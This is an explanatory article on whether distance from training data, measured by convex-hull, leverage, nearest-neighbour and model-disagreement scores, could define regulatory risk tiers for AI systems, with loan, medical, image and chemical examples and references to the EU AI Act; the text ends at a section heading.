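# Using distance from training data as a regulatory risk tier for AI systems

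## What a risk tier based on distance would involve

Developers usually test a machine-learning model on examples from the same source as its training data. A model that passes such a test may still do badly on inputs unlike anything in that data. Regulators could in principle measure how far an AI system's inputs lie from the model's training data and impose stricter duties where the distance is large. A risk tier is a legal class of systems or decisions subject to a fixed set of duties, and the boundary of a distance-based tier depends on this measurement.

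A hypothetical bank trains a model on 10,000 past borrowers, all between 25 and 60 years old, to predict whether an applicant will repay a loan. When a 75-year-old woman applies, the model returns a probability of repayment as it would for any applicant, with no indication that the bank's records contain nobody near her age. She may be an excellent borrower, but the bank has less evidence about people like her than about 40-year-olds. A distance-based tier would make that lack of evidence legally relevant.

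### Distribution shift, interpolation and extrapolation

The training distribution is the statistical pattern from which the 10,000 borrowers came. Nobody observes this pattern directly, and the bank has only the borrowers' records. If x is what the bank knows about an applicant and y is whether she repays, the pattern has two parts: P(x), how common each kind of applicant is, and P(y|x), how often applicants of a given kind repay. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a model is used on and those it was trained on.

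Sometimes only the inputs change. If the bank starts advertising to pensioners, P(x) shifts towards older people, while applicants of any given age and income repay as often as before. Statisticians call this covariate shift. New categories can also appear, such as applicants who live on a kind of work that did not exist when the bank collected its records, or loans that end in a way for which the model has no label. The relation between input and answer can also change, which is usually called concept drift. If interest rates double, 40-year-olds may default more often than earlier applicants of the same age with the same salaries and debts, which would change P(y|x) even if P(x) stayed the same.

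Distance from training data reveals only some of these changes. A 75-year-old applicant is far from the training records, and so is someone in a new occupation, if the bank records occupation. But the 40-year-old who applies after the rate rise looks like hundreds of earlier borrowers, so any score that compares only inputs will place her close to them. A distance-based tier would therefore miss this source of failure, however accurately distance is measured.

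For a single input, the older terms are interpolation and extrapolation. Roozbeh Yousefzadeh and Xuenan Cao, two researchers at Yale, define both using the convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains all the training points. A prediction is interpolation if the input is inside the hull and extrapolation if it is outside. With age as the only feature, the bank's hull is the interval from 25 to 60. The hull is harder to picture with more features. *To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?* (Yousefzadeh and Cao, 2022) gives the example of a hypothetical clinical model whose training patients are also aged 25 to 60, but whose Hispanic patients are all between 30 and 40. A Hispanic patient of 50 falls outside the hull, though neither the age nor the ethnicity is new to the model.

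Yousefzadeh and Cao point out that extrapolation does not establish that the distribution has shifted. A 61-year-old applicant may come from the same population as everyone else in the bank's files and just be older than anyone in that finite sample.

### Five choices

Any scheme of this kind has to settle five matters: the reference data, the representation, the distance score, the threshold and the legal consequence. In symbols, the rule attaches consequence C to an input x whenever

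s(φ(x), φ(R)) > t

where R is the reference data, φ turns each record into a list of numbers, s is the distance score and t is the threshold.

The reference data are the examples from which the regulator measures distance. Defining them as "the training set" leaves it unclear whether to include applicants the bank turned down. The bank may have thousands of them on file, but it knows the outcome only for people to whom it lent. Counting the rejected applicants would make the population look well covered, although the model learned nothing about repayment from them.

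An example shows how the representation, the score and the threshold fit together. Suppose the ages on file have a standard deviation (a common measure of spread) of nine years, and the score is the gap between an applicant and the most similar past borrower, counted in standard deviations. On age alone, the 75-year-old scores 15/9, or about 1.7, because the oldest borrower on file is 60. A second applicant, a 45-year-old man whose income is three standard deviations above the highest on file, scores zero on age alone because the data include plenty of other 45-year-olds.

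If the representation includes income as well as age, his score rises to at least 3. Hers stays at about 1.7, provided some 60-year-old borrower earned what she does. With a threshold of 1.5, the age-only version flags only her and the two-feature version flags both applicants. With a threshold of 2, the age-only version flags nobody and the two-feature version flags only him. The model and the two applicants are the same in all four cases. A statute that referred only to "distance from the training data" would not specify which of these results it required.

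The legal consequence could range from a log entry or a notice to the applicant to a check by a loan officer or a ban on automated refusals. *Should Machine Learning Models Report to Us When They Are Clueless?* (Yousefzadeh and Cao, 2022) proposed that every automated decision come with a report of whether the model had extrapolated. The choice of consequence affects where the threshold can sensibly be set. A low threshold does little damage if it only triggers log entries. But if the bank could not use the model at all beyond the threshold, 75-year-olds might become slower and more expensive to serve only because the bank had not lent to people their age before.

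### A whole system or a single decision

The loan example concerns one applicant, but most AI regulation applies to systems, and a distance-based tier could attach to either.

To tier a system, a regulator would estimate, before anyone uses it, what share of its expected inputs lies beyond the threshold. This requires a forecast of who will apply and a second threshold for the share itself. To tier a decision, the bank would compute the score for each applicant while the system runs, and the duty would apply case by case. This requires no forecast, but the software must have access to the reference data, or a summary of them, for as long as it is in use.

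These approaches can give very different results. Suppose the bank handles 20,000 applications a year and 1% come from people over 70. The model looks safe when measured as a system, since 99% of its inputs resemble the training data. Measuring each decision would show that 200 people a year, all over 70, receive predictions with little evidence behind them. A system-level tier could overlook a small group whose members are nearly always far from the training data. It is better suited to cases where the inputs change broadly, such as when the same model is sold to a lender in another country where half the applicants differ from those in the training data. Retraining the model is then probably more sensible than flagging half the applications one at a time.

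A system-level share also needs a baseline. Yousefzadeh and Cao set aside a fifth of more than a million health records of US veterans as test cases, and found that about 15% of those cases lay outside the convex hull of the remaining records. All the records came from the same dataset, so nothing suggests that the population had changed. A regulator who treated any share above zero as a warning would have put this model in a stricter tier before it was used on patients from elsewhere. For single decisions, Yousefzadeh and Cao suggest that regulation might have extrapolated predictions sent to a human expert in high-stakes uses.

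### How the EU AI Act sorts AI today

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the best-known system of risk tiers for AI. It has four classes, which the Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act* page ties to specific uses:

| Class | Examples of uses | Main legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Social scoring, "nudifier" apps | Prohibition |
| High risk | Recruitment, granting of loans, disease diagnosis | Testing, transparency and human supervision |
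| Limited risk | Chatbots, generated content | Duty to inform users |
| Minimal risk | Video games, spam filters | No duties under the Act |

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, with stricter ones for models that pose "systemic risk".

A system is high-risk if it is a product, or the safety component of a product, that already needs third-party assessment under EU product law, or if it serve one of the uses listed in Annex III of the Act. Listed systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they perform only a narrow procedural task, are exempt unless they profile individuals. The loan model qualifies as high-risk through Annex III, since the European Commission's *Essential Services* page gives credit scoring for consumer loans and mortgages as an example. It is high-risk for every applicant, including both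 the 40-year-old and the 75-year-old. The high-risk duties do not yet apply to it. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that a July 2026 amendment deferred them for stand-alone systems, including those for credit assessment.

The Act bases its classes on a definition of risk that combines the probability of a harm with its severity (European Commission, *Article 3*). Under *Recital 52*, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, stand-alone systems must pose a high risk by this measure because of their intended purpose, and must operate in areas that the Act specifies in advance. Legislators therefore made the judgement once for each type of use, and attached few numbers to it. Fabian Teichmann, a legal scholar, observes in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (2026) that the Act has no numeric thresholds for harms such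 as bias or intrusion on privacy, and leaves acceptable levels to developers, standards bodies and regulators.

The EU AI Act's high-risk classification does not consider distance from training data. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the Act as it stood at the end of July 2026. Article 7 lists eleven criteria that the Commission must weigh before it adds a use to Annex III, including the system's autonomy, the harm it has already caused, how much people depend on the result and how easily the result can be reversed. One criterion covers the nature and amount of the data that a system processes, but none covers how closely those data resemble the training set. The six-step checklist in the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* has no such step either. These sources cover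 only the EU's Act, and AI laws elsewhere may differ.

The duties for high-risk systems do partly reflect the idea. Article 10 requires training data to be sufficiently representative of the people on whom the provider (the company that supplies the system) intends it to be used. Article 13 requires instructions for use that include, where appropriate, specifications for the input data. The bank's supplier could specify "applicants aged 25 to 60", which would put the 75-year-old outside the model's stated inputs without anyone computing a score.

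The European Commission's *Article 42* is the nearest thing to a legal reward for closeness to training data. If a provider has trained and tested a high-risk system on data that reflect the geographical, behavioural, contextual or functional setting of its intended use, the law presumes that the system meets the corresponding part of Article 10. The presumption applies to the whole system, and the article sets no measure of how closely the data must reflect the setting. The presumption also does not change the system's risk class.

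The Act defines risk by both the probability and the severity of harm. Distance is at best evidence about probability, since a model may be more likely to err on inputs further from its training data. It doesn't measure severity. A program that sorts holiday photographs may misfile a picture unlike any in its training data, with little consequence, while the loan model may wrongly refuse a typical 40-year-old and prevent her from buying a house. A distance score therefore could not replace the Act's classes, though it might usefully separate better-supported decisions from worse-supported ones within the high-risk class.

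### What the score would have to do

A risk tier based on distance depends first on measurement. A regulator and a bank that follow the same written rule should arrive at the same number, so both need the reference data, or an agreed summary of them, and the rule must specify how the data are represented when distance is calculated. This is manageable for 10,000 loan records with a handful of columns, but much less clearly so for a general-purpose model, whose developers may not disclose its training data and whose users can type anything.

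The score must also track risk, which means it should rise with the rate of errors, and preferably with the rate of harmful errors. The evidence for this is mixed. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) treats models as generally less reliable outside the convex hull in practice, but notes that a point just outside the hull and close to known examples may get a better prediction than one inside it where examples are sparse. For example, a 61-year-old applicant could be a safer case for the model than a 35-year-old with a rare combination of income and debt.

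Finally, because people will gain or lose depending on which side of the score's threshold they fall, someone must be able to justify that threshold in court, and companies must not be able to move their systems across it easily. The simplest version of the loan rule fails the second requirement. It checks only whether an applicant's age falls within the range on file, so the bank can add one 80-year-old borrower to its 10,000 records and the 75-year-old woman no longer counts as an extrapolation, even though the training data contains almost no more information about people like her.

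## The convex hull test for interpolation and extrapolation

With age as the only feature, the bank can spot extrapolation by comparing an applicant with its youngest and oldest borrowers. With several features, checking each feature's range separately is not enough, as the 50-year-old Hispanic patient showed. The standard test for this case needs the training data but not the model, so a regulator could apply it to a system whose inner workings nobody understands.

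### Finding the closest mix of training points

Every point in the hull is a weighted average of training points. Suppose the bank has only three past borrowers: a 30-year-old earning €20,000, a 50-year-old earning €60,000 and a 60-year-old earning €30,000. A new applicant is 44 and earns €38,000. Weights of 40%, 40% and 20% on the three borrowers reproduce her age and income, so a prediction for her is interpolation.

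Another applicant is 35 and earns €50,000. Both figures are within the ranges on file, but the bank has never lent to anyone who was both young and a high earner, and no mix of the three borrowers matches him. With age measured in years and income in thousands of euros, the closest mix weights the 30-year-old at 35% and the 50-year-old at 65%, which gives a 43-year-old earning €46,000. The applicant is eight years younger and earns €4,000 more, so his distance from that mix is √(8² + 4²) ≈ 8.9.

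Yousefzadeh and Cao write the test as an optimisation problem. Given a new point x and training points x₁ to xₙ, a computer looks for the weights α₁ to αₙ that

minimise ‖α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + … + αₙxₙ − x‖

subject to α₁ + α₂ + … + αₙ = 1 and every αᵢ ≥ 0

where ‖·‖ is straight-line distance. If the smallest achievable distance is zero, x is in the hull. Any remaining gap means extrapolation, and comparing x with the closest mix shows which features account for it. The ban on negative weights is essential. Without it, the three borrowers above could reproduce an applicant of any age and income, and nobody would ever count as an extrapolation.

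A regulator who wants only a yes or no can check whether any permitted weights reproduce x exactly. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* formulates this check as a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently, whereas listing all the faces of the hull becomes impractical with many features. The paper also notes that the test is useless when there are more features than records, because the hull is then flat, like a sheet of paper in a room, and a new point will almost never land on it.

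The test also needs a rule for categorical features, because mixing records can produce fractions of a category. An equal mix of a male and a female borrower is half male, and a mix of occupations might be 20% nurse and 80% farmer. Yousefzadeh and Cao can require the closest mix to have whole categories, or relax that requirement for some features. One person in their census data, called Anong, is a 55-year-old unmarried executive from Thailand with a master's degree. No mix of training records matches her categories. If the test lets her type of work change to clerical, the closest mix is a 26-year-old Thai woman with slightly less education. If it ignores country of origin, the closest mix is a group of single white women of about Anong's age. The people an auditor reports as "the most similar people in the training data" therefore depend partly on which categories the test allows to vary.

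### How many ordinary cases fall outside

Yousefzadeh and Cao ran the test on three datasets. One of them, the Adult income dataset, is used to predict earnings from US census records and has 32,561 training cases and 16,281 test cases. Of the test cases, 52% were outside the hull. For 7%, no training case had the same gender, race, country of origin, class of work and marital status, so no change in age or working hours could bring those people into the hull. On average, the others outside would have had to change their years of education by 29% and their weekly hours by 27% to reach it, so they were not all borderline cases.

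In a credit-risk dataset from the scoring company FICO, 54% of the test cases were outside the convex hull of the training data, compared with about 15% for the veterans' health records. Both datasets have 23 features, so the number of features alone does not determine the share. Even with an exceptionally large training set of 838,860 records, the veterans' share was not close to zero.

Yousefzadeh and Cao propose that AI systems automatically log how far each case lies from the hull and in which features. They would have a human expert review only "statistically excessive" extrapolation, but do not say how much is excessive. If every case outside the hull required review, an expert would have to review about 8,500 of the 16,281 people in the Adult test set, all of whom come from the same census data as the training cases.

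The proposal also has a privacy problem, since the closest mix consists of real people's records. Yousefzadeh and Cao suggest that an authorised physician might see those records, while the patient would learn only that the model had extrapolated and in which features, such as age or body mass index. Where an auditor cannot have the training data, they suggest replacing the hull with an approximation built from other points. Existing methods can do this with a guaranteed maximum error.

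### The distance depends on the units

Logging "how far" assumes that the distance means something. One of the veterans, whom Yousefzadeh and Cao call Bob, lies 189 from the hull, close to the average of about 175 for patients outside it. He is 59, underweight and has severe kidney disease. The closest mix is a healthier man of 54. Squaring the gap in each feature and adding the squares gives 189², so it is possible to work out how much each feature contributes:

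| Feature | Bob | Closest mix | Share of squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platelet count | 133 | 256 | 42% |
| CD4 count (immune cells) | 204 | 296 | 24% |
| Estimated kidney filtration rate | 5 | 88 | 19% |
| Creatinine | 10.9 | 1.1 | 0.3% |

Bob's creatinine is ten times that of the closest mix, which is a sign of kidney failure. Yet it hardly affects his distance, because healthy creatinine values are around 1 in the units used here, while platelet counts run into the hundreds. Many laboratories outside the United States report creatinine in micromoles per litre, which multiplies the figures by about 88. Using those units for the same patient and training data would raise the distance between Bob and the same mix from 189 to almost 890, and creatinine would make up about 95% of the squared distance. A different mix would then be closest, so the final figure would be somewhat lower.

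Whether Bob is inside or outside the hull does not depend on the units, because rescaling a feature stretches the hull and the new point together. This is an advantage over a rule such as "refer every case more than 150 from the hull", whose results change with the units. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation, as in the loan example, would remove that dependence. The leverage scores that chemists use do so too, and also allow for correlations between features. But dividing by the standard deviation gives one standard deviation of platelets the same importance as one of creatinine, which is a medical judgement that no formula can justify.

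Missing data can also distort the distance. Yousefzadeh and Cao describe a typical case in the FICO data whose "net fraction installment burden", a measure of outstanding debt, is recorded as −8, the dataset's code for missing information. The calculation treats −8 as a quantity, and the gap of 20 between it and the closest mix's value of 12 accounts for 29% of the squared distance.

### Why almost everything is outside in high dimensions

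A point is outside the hull if, in at least one direction, it is more extreme than every training point. A direction can be a single feature or any weighted combination of features, so each added feature creates many new ways to be extreme. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that with more than about 100 dimensions, a new point practically never falls inside the hull.

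They cite a theorem about points drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions. In their statement of it, the probability that a new point lies in the convex hull of N earlier points tends to 1 as d grows if N is greater than 2^(d/2)/d, and to 0 if N is smaller. For d = 100, the threshold is about 10^13 points. The theorem describes a limit, so the threshold for a particular d is only a rough guide.

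The hull needs far more than the threshold of near 2^(d/2) points to be likely to contain a typical new case. That threshold comes from work in the 1980s on when at least one of N random points falls inside the hull of the others, and one such point among ten trillion is enough to meet it. A regulator would want to know the chance that a typical new case falls inside. *Phase transition for the volume of high-dimensional random polytopes* (Bonnet, Kabluchko and Turchi, 2019) derives the share of the ball that the hull covers, which equals that chance. To cover a share e^(−x), the number of points must grow like (d/2x)^(d/2), so covering half the ball in 100 dimensions takes roughly 10^93 points. This correction strengthens the case made by Balestriero and colleagues, since no dataset will approach either number.

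Real data are not uniform in a ball, so Balestriero and colleagues also measured hull membership for three standard image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR (small photographs) and ImageNet (larger photographs). They turned each image into 512 numbers, called an embedding, in three ways: with a random projection, with an untrained neural network and with a network already trained on ImageNet. They then picked 10, 20 or 30 of the 512 numbers at random and computed the percentage of test images inside the hull of the training images:

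| Images | Embedding | 10 dimensions | 20 dimensions | 30 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Random projection | 83 | 12 | 0 |
| MNIST | Untrained network | 94 | 21 | 0 |
| MNIST | Trained network | 95 | 52 | 14 |
| CIFAR | Random projection | 89 | 41 | 15 |
| CIFAR | Untrained network | 88 | 23 | 0 |
| CIFAR | Trained network | 92 | 21 | 0 |
| ImageNet | Random projection | 81 | 48 | 22 |
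| ImageNet | Untrained network | 91 | 30 | 3 |
| ImageNet | Trained network | 90 | 26 | 1 |

Some of these figures vary a lot with the choice of dimensions (the 52 has a margin of ±17), but they fall from left to right in every case. ImageNet had a million training images and the others had 50,000, but the extra images helped little. Using the full embeddings cannot put a larger share of points inside the hull, because weights that reproduce all 512 numbers also reproduce any 30 of them. Adding a number to the representation can therefore move a point out of the hull but never into it. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) reports that all the test images for standard image classifiers lie outside the hull, whether the representation is pixels or a network's internal activations. Yousefzadeh (2022), in *Over-parameterization*, found the same in a learned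 space of 64 dimensions.

This also gives companies an easy way to avoid the stricter tier. If a bank drops features from the representation, the number of applicants who count as extrapolations can fall but cannot rise, so the rule would have to specify which features to use.

Balestriero and colleagues conclude that extrapolation is "not an indicator of generalization performances", meaning it does not show whether a model will do well on new data. Image classifiers match or beat people on tests in which nearly every image is outside the hull, so being outside cannot in itself be a sign of failure. This is a strong argument against a rule with only two tiers, inside and outside the hull. It is a weaker argument against using distance in general, because they did not compare error rates for images near the hull and far from it. They also call for better geometric definitions of extrapolation.

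### Can a better representation rescue the test?

Images have far fewer degrees of freedom than pixels, but this does not by itself make a new image more likely to fall inside the convex hull of the training data. The relevant dimension is that of the smallest flat space containing the data, and even a curve can bend through many dimensions. Balestriero and colleagues simulated data on a curve, where a single number fixes the position of each point, and found that having so few degrees of freedom made no difference. On a circle, for example, the angle alone describes every point, but a new point always lies outside the polygon that joins the earlier ones.

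Test images are more likely to fall inside the convex hull of the training data if a network first flattens the curved shape that the data form. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, trained simple networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and took the activations of their last hidden layer, which had 128 units. He then compressed these activations with an autoencoder, a second network that passes data through a narrow layer and then reconstructs them. To check how much information the compression lost, he fed the reconstructed activations back into the original network and measured its accuracy. Accuracy stayed about the same with eight dimensions, and sometimes with four. In spaces that small, almost all the test images were inside the hull. With 16 dimensions, about half were.

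So the same network and the same test images can count as nearly all interpolation or nearly all extrapolation, depending on the representation. Bonnasse-Gahot's accuracy check suggests that a regulator could limit this choice by requiring the smallest representation that preserves the model's performance. But a useful tier must place ordinary inputs inside the hull and unusual ones outside it, and he tested only ordinary ones. Compression can also hide extrapolation, as Balestriero and colleagues found when they used eight popular methods to reduce the corners of a high-dimensional cube to two dimensions. Each corner of the cube is outside the hull of all the others, but in the resulting pictures many appeared to be surrounded by the rest.

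Bonnasse-Gahot also found that closeness to the nearest training example predicted a correct answer better than hull membership did, which favours a graded score over a yes-or-no test.

### Outside the hull is not out of distribution

As the 61-year-old applicant showed, a case outside the hull is not necessarily out-of-distribution, that is, from somewhere other than the training distribution. In high dimensions, nearly every new case from the training distribution lies outside the hull. A photograph of a dog and an X-ray of a liver may both lie outside the hull of an object-recognition model's training images, in which case the plain test gives the same result for both, even though the model was built to recognize dogs and not livers.

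Political scientists faced a version of this problem earlier. King and Zeng's *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals* warned that answers to "what if" questions far from the available data can rest mostly on modelling assumptions that few people would defend. It also promoted the convex hull as a way to detect such questions. Simulations later showed that diagnostics of this kind become too severe as the number of records per variable falls, and flag cases even where extrapolation would cause no bias. The warning is still reasonable, since the data cannot show whether the assumptions hold that far away. But a legal tier imposes regulatory burdens whenever a case is flagged, even if the flag is false.

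### Enlarged hulls

One remedy is to add a margin. *Mixed-Integer Optimization with Constraint Learning* (2021) deals with computers that search for the best decision, such as the contents of a food-aid basket, with the help of a learned model that predicts, for example, whether people will like the food. Such searches tend to end up at extreme solutions, where the model is least reliable, so the method confines them to the hull of the training data. In response to the findings of Balestriero and colleagues, it also offers a looser version that accepts x if some mix of training points comes within a distance ε of it:

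α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + … + αₙxₙ = x + s, with ‖s‖ ≤ ε

In the notation of the previous section, the distance to the hull is the score and ε is the threshold t. The plain test sets t = 0. A larger t can allow ordinary cases to pass, but it makes the result depend on units again, so a regulator has to choose between a test that is too strict and one that needs an agreed scale.

The margin can also reduce accuracy. Zhu and Burer (2025), in *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning*, tested a stricter hull in which the same weights, applied to the known outcomes, must also give the model's prediction. They used seven mathematical functions with between 2 and 10 inputs, whose true values they knew. When they widened this hull by 5% and then 10% of the diameter of the input space, the prediction error at the chosen solution rose in nearly every comparison. An optimiser picked these solutions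 because the model rated them highly. Loan applicants aren't selected that way, so the effect may be smaller for them.

A hull can also be too large, because it includes any empty space between groups of training points. *Mixed-Integer Optimization with Constraint Learning* therefore sorts the data into clusters and gives each its own hull. This would help against the trick of adding one 80-year-old borrower to the bank's files. If the clustering puts that borrower in a group of his own, his hull is a single point, and the 75-year-old applicant is outside both that point and the main group's range of 25 to 60.

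*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) also enlarges the hull, by allowing limited negative weights, and builds it from whole datasets instead of single records. Suppose 10% of one lender's applicants are over 60 and 20% of another's are. In an ordinary mix of the two populations, the share over 60 is between 10% and 20%, but weighting the first lender −0.5 and the second 1.5 gives 25%. The paper uses these extrapolated mixes to train models to handle larger shifts. A regulator might use the idea to set a tier for a whole system, by checking whether the population in a new country resembles a mix of the populations in the training data. The number of dimensions would then depend on the number of datasets, not the number of features in each record.

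Engineers still use the hull. For example, *Optimization with Dynamic Constraint Learning (DCL)* (2026) searches only within the hull of the sample points, and mentions an ellipsoid shaped to the spread of the data as an alternative. The hull suits this work because a search that rejects a good candidate can usually find another, but a loan applicant who is rejected has no other record to submit.

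### Whether an inside/outside rule can separate anything

A two-tier rule based on the plain convex hull would put nearly every image in the stricter tier, including ordinary images on which the model performs well. The same is probably true for any representation with more than a few dozen dimensions. The stricter tier's duties would then in effect apply to all uses of the system. Compressing the representation can instead put nearly every ordinary input in the lighter tier, but strange inputs may end up there too.

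When a table has at most a couple of dozen features and a great many records, some cases fall inside the hull and some outside, so the rule can separate them. Having a physician review the 15% of veterans outside the hull might be affordable, but the same rule would send more than half of the people in the Adult and FICO data to review. Being outside the hull is therefore a reasonable trigger for a log entry in such systems, provided the rule specifies which features to use and how to treat categories, but it is too weak a reason to ban an automated decision.

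## Applicability domain scores in chemistry

Chemists have long measured how far a case lies from the training data, not only whether it lies outside. They needed these distance scores for QSAR (quantitative structure-activity relationship) models, which predict a property of a chemical, such as its toxicity, from its structure. Software converts each molecule into a list of numbers called descriptors, such as its weight or number of chlorine atoms. Using chemicals already tested in laboratories, the model learns how the descriptors relate to the property. In the notation of the loan example, the tested chemicals are the reference data R and the descriptors are the representation φ.

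QSAR models predict a chemical's properties from its structure, which costs far less than a laboratory test and harms no animals. But a model trained on a few hundred chemicals will return a number for any molecule, including those unlike its training data. In 2004 the OECD adopted five principles for the regulatory use of QSAR models, and the third requires a defined domain of applicability. *Comparison of Different Approaches to Define the Applicability Domain of QSAR Models* (Sahigara, Mansouri and colleagues, 2012) notes that REACH, the EU's chemicals law, accepts predictions in place of missing tests if the user can justify the model.

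Sushko (2011), in *Applicability domain of QSAR models*, quotes the standard definition of the domain as the range of structures and responses within which a model predicts with a given reliability. Distance isn't part of this definition, but many of the scores in use measure distance from the training data, on the assumption that reliability falls as that distance grows.

### Scores computed from descriptors

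The simplest test uses descriptor ranges. A chemical is inside the domain if

minⱼ ≤ xⱼ ≤ maxⱼ for every descriptor j

where minⱼ and maxⱼ are the lowest and highest training values. The resulting box always contains the convex hull, so it is more lenient. Sahigara and colleagues point out that the box ignores correlations between descriptors. Rotating its axes to follow the main directions of the data helps with that, but the box can still contain large empty regions.

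Leverage measures how far a chemical is from the centre of the training data, allowing for the spread of each descriptor and the correlations between them:

h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x

Here x lists the new chemical's descriptors, and each row of X lists the descriptors of one training chemical. Both x and each row of X start with a 1 for the model's constant term. For K descriptors and N training chemicals, the average leverage in the training set is (K + 1)/N. The usual warning limit is three times that average, 3(K + 1)/N.

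Leverage does not depend on the descriptors' units, but it does not reflect gaps in the training data. If a model's training values are the whole numbers from 1 to 5 and from 16 to 20, the value 10.5 has a leverage of 0.1, the lowest possible, although the nearest training value is 5.5 away.

A nearest-neighbour score does register such gaps. It averages the distances from x to its k closest training chemicals:

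s(x) = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ)/k

Chemists often measure the distance between two molecules as 1 minus their Tanimoto similarity instead of using straight-line distance. Tanimoto similarity is the number of structural fragments the two molecules share divided by the number that occur in either. If one molecule has 20 fragments, another has 25 and they share 15, then 30 fragments occur in either, so their similarity is 15/30, or 0.5, and their distance is also 0.5.

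With k = 1, a single unusual training example can make a whole region look familiar. The record of the bank's 80-year-old borrower would reduce the 75-year-old applicant's distance from 15 years to 5. With k = 5, and several 60-year-olds on file, it would reduce the distance only from 15 years to 13. A larger k therefore limits the effect of one example, but the regulator also has to choose k.

Density methods estimate how crowded the training data are around x. Each training chemical contributes a small hill of probability, and the score is the average height of the hills at x:

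f(x) = (1/N) × [K_w(x − x₁) + … + K_w(x − x_N)]

where K_w is the shape of a hill of width w. Low density means that x is far from most of the data. Sahigara and colleagues used bell-shaped hills and set the limit at a percentile of the training chemicals' own densities. These methods can follow gaps and irregular shapes, but the result depends on w. With a very small w, even ordinary chemicals appear isolated, and with a very large one the gaps disappear. Density also becomes hard to estimate when there are many descriptors.

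A fragment test checks whether a molecule contains a structural fragment that no training molecule has. It flags molecule x if F(x) \ F(R) is not empty, where F(x) is the set of fragments in x and F(R) is the set found in the training data R. Chemists can immediately see why a molecule was flagged, which would also help a company contest the flag. However, a fragment counts as known even if only one training molecule contains it, and the test can miss unfamiliar combinations of familiar fragments. A related approach limits a model to named chemical classes. Sushko (2012), in slides also titled *Applicability domain of QSAR models*, calls that approach easy to interpret but too broad.

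### One value, several verdicts

A small example shows how far these methods can disagree. Suppose a straight-line model has one descriptor and ten training values, the whole numbers from 1 to 10. Their mean is 5.5 and their squared deviations from it add up to 82.5. The leverage formula then reduces to

h = 1/10 + (x − 5.5)²/82.5

and the warning limit is 3 × 2/10 = 0.6. The value 11 scores 0.47 and passes, although it is outside the range of the training data. The value 12 scores 0.61 and fails.

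Adding two other scores, one of them with two different limits, gives these results:

| Score | Limit | Value 11 | Value 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptor range | 1 to 10 | Outside | Outside |
| Leverage | 0.6 | 0.47, inside | 0.61, outside |
| Mean distance to five nearest values | 3, the largest in the training data | 3, inside | 4, outside |
| Distance from the mean | 5, twice the training average | 5.5, outside | 6.5, outside |
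| Distance from the mean | 7.5, three times the training average | 5.5, inside | 6.5, inside |

Every row is correct. The last two use the same score and differ only in whether the limit is two or three times the average.

The leverage limit also does not mark a sudden increase in risk. If the straight-line relation holds everywhere and the noise has variance σ², a new prediction at leverage h has error variance σ²(1 + h). The typical error at 12 is therefore only about 5% larger than at 11. The greater danger is that the relation stops being a straight line somewhere beyond 10, and the formula cannot show whether it does.

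Sahigara and colleagues compared the main methods on two published models that predict how strongly a chemical accumulates in living organisms. The models had 378 training compounds, and the tests used 95 compounds from the same dataset and 108 from another source. The researchers found no strict rules in the literature for setting the limit on distance-based scores, so they had to try several limits, including the largest training distance and two or three times the average, before they could compare the methods. They concluded that the choice of limit strongly affects which compounds count as extrapolations.

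They checked each method by comparing prediction error for compounds inside and outside the domain, a check that would be useful to a regulator too. If the model does better on the compounds outside, the method has probably drawn the boundary in the wrong place.

Developers can now run many of these tests with little effort. *Scikit-fingerprints* (2026) describes a free software library with 11 of them, including ranges, the convex hull, leverage and nearest neighbours. A company could also try all 11 and report the one that suited its product best.

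### Disagreement among models

Another family of scores ignores the descriptors and looks at predictions. A chemist trains several models, for example on different subsets of the data or with different algorithms, and measures how much their answers for the same chemical vary:

s(x) = √( [(y₁ − ȳ)² + … + (y_M − ȳ)²] / (M − 1) )

where y₁ to y_M are the M models' predictions and ȳ is their average. For yes-or-no predictions, the score can be the share of models that disagree with the majority. If four models out of five call a chemical toxic, the score is 20%.

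The best-known comparison of the two families concerns the Ames test, which uses bacteria to check whether a chemical causes mutations. Twelve research groups built 29 models from 4,361 compounds and predicted the results for another 2,181. The individual models were right about 75% to 81% of the time, and a consensus of all of them reached 83%. Two laboratories that run the test agree about 90% of the time, so Sushko, Novotarskyi and colleagues (2010) used 90% accuracy as the target in *Applicability Domains for Classification Problems*. They ranked each score by how many compounds it could select while keeping the models' accuracy on those compounds at 90%.

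Sushko's thesis gives the average ranks of 14 scores across 20 models, where 1 is best. These are some of them:

| Score | Computed from | Average rank on test compounds |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement combined with closeness to the yes/no boundary | Predictions | 1.8 |
| Share of models that agree | Predictions | 2.2 |
| Closeness of one model's output to the yes/no boundary | Predictions | 6.7 |
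| Leverage relative to the training maximum | Descriptors | 9.0 |
| Mean distance to three nearest neighbours (two versions) | Descriptors | 10.2 and 12.3 |
| Leverage | Descriptors | 12.5 |

One of the best disagreement scores could isolate a group of compounds that the models predicted with 90% accuracy. This group made up 41% to 69% of the compounds, depending on the model. Leverage could not isolate such a group for any model. On the 681 compounds that the disagreement score ranked as least reliable, the models were right only about 52% of the time, hardly better than chance.

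The top scores had an advantage because they drew on the consensus model, which was the most accurate. With those scores excluded, the best remaining scores still came from predictions. But one prediction-based score, which compared the models' predictions for a new compound with their predictions for training compounds, ranked 11.7, near the bottom.

Sushko attributes the weakness of descriptor distances to "activity cliffs", where a small change in structure causes a large change in a chemical's effect. The effect of a molecule near a cliff may be hard to predict even if the molecule closely resembles the training data. Models trained in different ways tend to place the cliff in slightly different positions, so their predictions for that molecule differ.

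### Why disagreement is not distance

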